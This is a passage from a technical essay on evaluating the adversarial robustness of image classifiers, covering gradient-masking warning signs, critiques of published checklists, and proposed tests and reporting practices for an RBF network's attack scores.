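The largest studies didn't pick only models with doubtful scores, which would have made these failure rates uninformative. The 2018 study covered every paper at one conference that met its criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose accepted papers that each illustrated a different idea, and published the results for all thirteen. Croce and Hein tested the models they could obtain, but some designers didn't reply or couldn't supply one, and it's hard to know whether the missing models would have done better or worse. Only the smaller studies started from a suspicious result or, like the one on front ends, set out to document a failure.

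The more important selection happened earlier, when the designers developed and published their defences. A designer who tries many variants and keeps the one that scores highest under attack will sometimes keep one that isn't robust but makes the attack fail. Reviewers are then more likely to accept the paper if the score is high. The plain RBF network went through much less of this selection, since Saralajew and colleagues included it as a baseline and had no reason to tune it for robustness. Readers can still introduce a similar bias if they single it out because it scored well.

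The data and norm also differ. Most of the re-attacked models classify colour photographs under L∞ budgets, where ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training remains effective empirically, but it lowers clean accuracy and its robustness doesn't transfer to other kinds of attack. The certified defences it reviews usually cover only very small perturbations. On colour photographs, a high score without adversarial training is a strong reason for suspicion.

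On MNIST with small L2 budgets, the exact calculation confirmed nearly all of the nearest-neighbour classifier's score. The history of failed defences alone can therefore lead someone to expect, wrongly, that a better attack would bring the score close to zero.

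## Tests that tell a failed attack from a robust model

We can't tell from the history of other models whether AutoAttack failed on the RBF network, but tests on the network itself might show whether it did. Most of these tests compare two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other on any model. If that attack does worse, it has missed adversarial examples.

### Warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes five signs that a model's gradients are misleading an attack. One sign is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. An iterated attack can take the same step and then keep improving, so if it succeeds less often, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. De Alfaro's ReLU network showed this sign, with an accuracy of 2.0% under a single-step attack and 67.4% under PGD, an iterated attack.

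A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and copy the black-box method. If it does, the gradients probably misled the white-box attack. The comparison is valid only if both attacks use the same norm and budget. Boenisch and colleagues compared PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3 with the Boundary attack at L2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, so their evidence that the black-box attack did better is less direct than it looks.

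With an unlimited budget, an attack should fool any model on every image. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) explains that the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, and no classifier can recognise anything in a uniform grey square. On MNIST, no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so an L2 budget of 0.5 × 28 = 14 is enough. The attacker can then turn every test image into the same grey square, and the model will give them all the same answer, which is right for about one digit in ten. If accuracy is still 30% after an attack with that budget, the attack has failed on at least 18% of the images, whatever the model.

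Another check is random search, in which the attacker tries 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If one causes an error on an image where the gradient attack found nothing, the gradient attack missed an error that was easy to find. Finding no errors means much less. A random perturbation of length 1 in 784 dimensions typically moves an image only 1/28, or 0.036, towards a given flat boundary, and the largest such movement in 100,000 draws is about 0.15. Random search at ε = 1.0 will therefore miss nearly every adversarial example beyond a flat boundary 0.2 or more away.

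The last of the five signs is that a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Every perturbation within a small budget also lies within a larger one, so a much larger budget should produce many more errors. Extra iterations should also raise the success rate, and Boenisch and colleagues include this in their list of seven checks. They also check that a direct attack does better than adversarial examples made for a similar model.

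Any of these signs is good evidence that someone could improve the attack. It doesn't tell us how far the score would then fall.

### Passing the checks

The comparisons can't reveal a weakness that all the attacks share. If every attack misses the same adversarial examples, the scores may still come out in the expected order. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that their signs of masked gradients might not cover every case, but later papers used the signs as a test that a defence could pass.

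*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight such papers and presents a counterexample, a defence called Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers, and the network learns how strong the noise should be while it trains on attacked images. The defence's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

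Popovic and colleagues trained image networks with and without noise in the weights, all on attacked images. They attacked the networks using ten-step PGD with five restarts, then repeated the attack with the gradient averaged over 25 draws of the noise. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
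|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| One noise strength per layer | 82.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| One noise strength per channel | 82.5 | 60.4 | 42.6 |
| One noise strength per weight | 79.8 | 63.4 | 48.0 |

The network without noise has the same gradient every time, so averaging doesn't affect it. The noise seems to add about 10 points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but all three noisy networks do worse than the one without noise once the attacker averages the gradients. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks of two designs at two budgets and found the same reversal in all 16.

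Popovic and colleagues' argument has a gap, because they relied on the original paper's finding that none of the five signs was present and didn't repeat the checks on their own, larger networks. Strictly, they showed masking in one set of models, while the checklist was passed by another. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but admit that it might still miss some masking. That attack is no help with an RBF network, which makes no random choices.

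Gomes tested a network closer to the RBF case, an image classifier supplied by another researcher. It was trained in the ordinary way, except for a limit on the size of each weight update. It makes no random choices and had no robustness training. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 54.0% under a one-step attack, 41.0% under a black-box attack and 11.5% under PGD, which is the expected order. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD to 4.0%, and removing the limit on perturbation size lowered it to zero. The network therefore passes the four checks that these numbers allow. Yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero at the original budget, finding adversarial examples for all of the 11.5% of images on which PGD had failed.

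One of the masked private networks that Boenisch and colleagues trained also passed the unlimited-budget check. The Carlini and Wagner attack fooled it on every image, but some of the images it produced were completely black. An attack can succeed by erasing the digit even if it can't find the small perturbations that would have been enough.

### Attempts to measure masking

Gomes wanted to measure how strongly a model masks its gradients, so that researchers wouldn't need to design a new attack for each model. He tried five measures on CIFAR-10 networks and preferred two. One compares the directions of the perturbations from a one-step attack and a ten-step PGD attack. The other compares the perturbations after successive PGD steps. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

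If the first gradient gives a good attack direction, later steps should not change it much. The table shows accuracies in per cent at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and how closely the one-step and PGD directions agree.

| Training | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| On one-step attacks (budget 16/255) | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
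| With limited weight updates | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 |
| On PGD attacks (budget 8/255) | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 |

Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published defences. Gomes counts every network in the table as masked except those trained normally or on PGD attacks. The measure separates the PGD-trained network from the masked ones, but the normally trained network has the lowest agreement, and PGD fooled it on every image. PGD's largest errors, 34.5 and 28.5 points, were on the two published defences, whose agreement is in the middle of the range. So the measure mostly indicates how badly a one-step attack will do, which is of little use to someone who already runs AutoAttack.

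Gomes also suggests a large gap between one-step and stronger attacks as a sixth warning sign. The ordinary network has a 43-point gap without any masking, so this sign gives false alarms. He seems to have had doubts, since the paper's argument still contains the drafting note "I am not super sure about this next part".

For RBF networks, high agreement can be just as misleading. In the earlier example with two narrow units, every gradient points directly away from the centre of the right class. A one-step L2 attack and an iterated one would therefore go in the same direction, giving a perfect agreement of 1, and both would miss the boundary 1.25 away. Gomes notes that the values depend on the network's design and recommends comparing a model with a robust one of the same kind. Even then, the measure shows only whether the gradients agree, and they can all point in the wrong direction.

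### The signs in the RBF results

The RBF network clearly passes one of the checks, since its accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows, to 29.9% at ε = 1.58.

We can use this to set a rough limit on how much the attack score overstates robust accuracy. Suppose AutoAttack fails completely on some images, whatever the budget, and works perfectly on the rest. The images on which it fails must all be among the 29.9% that survive at ε = 1.58. The score at ε = 1.0 could then be at most 29.9 points too high, which would put the exact robust accuracy between 32.0% and 61.9%. A test at a larger budget would narrow this range. If only 3% survived at ε = 4, the score at ε = 1.0 could be at most 3 points too high.

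That calculation depends on the all-or-nothing assumption, which may be false. AutoAttack's first PGD steps are twice the budget, so a larger budget also makes the attack search farther. With a budget of 1.58, it could find an adversarial example at distance 0.9 that it would miss with a budget of 1.0. The published scores are therefore evidence against gross masking, but they don't establish a lower limit.

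Saralajew and colleagues do not report enough to check the other signs. They give one combined AutoAttack score per budget for the RBF network, without separate results for the four attacks, so readers cannot tell whether Square Attack beat the gradient attacks. They also report no results for a one-step attack, random search, an unlimited budget or 64-bit arithmetic. On numerical precision, they say only that they converted the images to "float", which in most machine-learning software means 32 bits.

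*Less is more* describes how AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence. In the standard suite, later attacks run only on the images that earlier ones failed to break, so a low count for Square Attack might just mean that it ran last. Separate results would be easy to get from the published code, but the evaluator has to run each attack on all the test images.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

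Before the attack, an evaluator could check the 20 trained temperatures σ. The largest possible squared distance is 784 and the underflow limit is about 104, so no response can underflow on a valid image if every σ is above 7.6. If the values are much smaller, it would be worth counting the gradients that are zero or nearly zero on the images that survived the attack.

Switching to *64-bit arithmetic* raises the underflow limit from 104 to about 745. The evaluator should also reduce the constant of 10⁻¹² that AutoAttack adds to the length of L2 gradients, or very small gradients will still barely move the input. If the score drops, rounding was keeping the attack from finding adversarial examples. If it doesn't, rounding probably isn't the explanation, but the gradients could still point the wrong way, as they do in the example with two narrow units.

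The evaluator can rescale the logits by multiplying all ten class scores by a positive number chosen for each image, such as one that makes the right class lead by exactly 1. If accuracy under the cross-entropy attack then drops, saturation or tiny scores had weakened the attack. The drop would affect the 61.9% figure only if some of the newly broken images had survived the whole suite. If accuracy doesn't drop, the scale of the scores is unlikely to be why the attack failed.

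*A loss on logarithms.* Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack worked on narrow kernels but became unreliable when class scores were negative, as they can be in a plain RBF network. The certificate's split of the score gap into P, the contributions that favour the right class, and Q, those that favour the wrong one, avoids this problem because neither can be negative. As long as both contain at least one unit, the attacker can minimise

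log P − log Q,

which falls below zero exactly when the wrong class overtakes the right one. The logarithm of a unit's response is simply −d²/σ, so the program can work from that number and never has to store a response too small for the computer. This is the loss that gave the right direction in the two-unit example.

Nine runs per image, one for each wrong digit, would cover every possible misclassification. If they broke many of the images that survived AutoAttack, the network's exponentials had been hindering the attack without making the network robust to small perturbations. If they broke almost none, I would consider that better evidence of robustness than another run with the usual losses, because this loss removes a weakness specific to RBF units.

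*Many restarts.* The logarithm doesn't help when a nearby unit draws the attack towards a peak that is too low to change the answer, so the attacker also needs different starting points. Croce and Hein used five restarts for each gradient attack in an early version of AutoAttack, but random starts all have much the same effect on an RBF network because, like random search, they barely move the image towards any particular centre. Starting with a full step towards each of the 20 centres in turn would work better, as would drawing starts from the small set of directions that can affect the outputs. If the score keeps falling as restarts are added, the search isn't finished. If the first few starts find every error that 100 starts find, local peaks are probably not the problem.

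Recent attacks could reduce the computation needed for testing. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, start AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy loss and switch to another loss during the run. They report that this untargeted attack is almost as effective as the one that tries each wrong class, and it takes much less computation. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that temporarily exceeds the perturbation budget and then returns to it, which may help it get past obstacles inside the permitted region. On 105 robust models, it succeeded more often than AutoAttack and needed less computation. Neither result shows how well the attacks work on exponential units.

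Attacking beyond the budget also allows a check that needs no new search. About 32 in 100 test images survive AutoAttack at ε = 1.0 but not at 1.58. For each of these images, the evaluator can shorten the successful perturbation in small steps until the classifier is right again. If a perturbation shorter than 1.0 still causes an error, AutoAttack missed an adversarial example at the smaller budget. If none can be shortened that far, the result supports the published score only a little, because a shorter perturbation may exist in another direction.

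The Boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It uses only the predicted labels, so small gradients and saturated probabilities don't affect it. Boenisch and colleagues ran it for 25,000 iterations and saw no further gain from more. If it fooled an RBF network on many images where AutoAttack had failed, masking would be the obvious explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a search that uses only labels can be inefficient in 784 dimensions.

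The evaluator can copy the network, increase the width σ of every unit, attack the copy and test the resulting images on the original. Wider units respond at greater distances, so the copy's gradients may lead to centres that the original's gradients don't. If this fools the original on many images where the direct attack failed, that is evidence of gradient masking, as it was when researchers bypassed the front end in the 2024 study. A low success rate is only weak evidence of robustness, because changing σ also moves the decision boundaries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using a substitute component for both the outputs and the gradients was sometimes useless or many times less effective than using it for the gradients alone. If the transfer fails, the evaluator should therefore calculate gradients with the wide units and outputs with the original network.

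Most of these runs are more informative when they succeed than when they fail, so the evaluator also needs to test each attack on a model whose robust accuracy is known. GLVQ is suitable because its exact robust accuracy can be computed. Replacing each distance d with a score of exp(−d²/σ) doesn't change its decisions as long as all prototypes share one σ. An evaluator could run AutoAttack on the same GLVQ model with σ set to 58, 5, 1 and 0.4. The exact robust accuracy would be identical each time, so any rise in the accuracy measured under attack would come from the narrower exponentials. If the measured accuracy stayed close to the exact value at the temperatures found in the trained RBF network, underflow and steep units would be poor explanations for that network's 61.9%. The free weights would still need testing on the RBF network itself.

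### What to report

Scores at several budgets are necessary because testing at a single budget can rank models wrongly, as it did for the RBF network and GLVQ. They also show whether the attack keeps improving as the budget grows. Saralajew and colleagues plot curves over many budgets for some versions of CBC but give only three points for the RBF network. A curve that continues until accuracy is close to zero would make a separate unlimited-budget check unnecessary.

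Reports should give clean accuracy beside every attack score, since the score can't exceed it. When two models differ in clean accuracy, it also helps to report their scores on the images that both classify correctly. The corrected comparison of the RBF network and GLVQ had to rely on guesses about those images.

A control is a model without the feature under study, attacked with the same code. In the noise experiment, Popovic and colleagues also trained a network without noise, which reached 50.9% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 44.5% for the network with noise. Without this control, the 44.5% would have looked like a success for the noise. The control should have a similar clean accuracy, so that clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference under attack. A linear classifier would be suitable for the RBF network because it also reaches about 92% on MNIST. Without the limits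 on pixel values, an image's distance to each of the classifier's boundaries is the gap between two class scores divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. With the limits, a quadratic program gives the exact distance. The control would then show both how robust a simple model of this accuracy usually is and how close AutoAttack comes to measuring the true robustness.

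The report should count an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each reduce a model's accuracy to 60%. If they break the same images, the combined accuracy is 60%, but if they break entirely different ones, it is 20%. Averaging the two scores or quoting the lower one would give 60% in both cases. The separate scores are also worth reporting, so that readers can check whether a black-box attack did better than a gradient attack.

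Masking could affect one trained network more than another, for example because one of its temperatures became very small. An average over training runs would conceal this, so the results for each run can matter too. At ε = 1.58, the RBF network's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over five runs, compared with 0.4 for GLVQ.

When a proof exists, an evaluation should report the certified robust accuracy next to the attack score, even if the certified figure is low. One version of the new CBC had a certified accuracy of 0.2% and an attack score of 68.1%, and another had 36.0% and 61.5%. The gap is smaller in the second version, so a failed attack could have inflated its score by much less.
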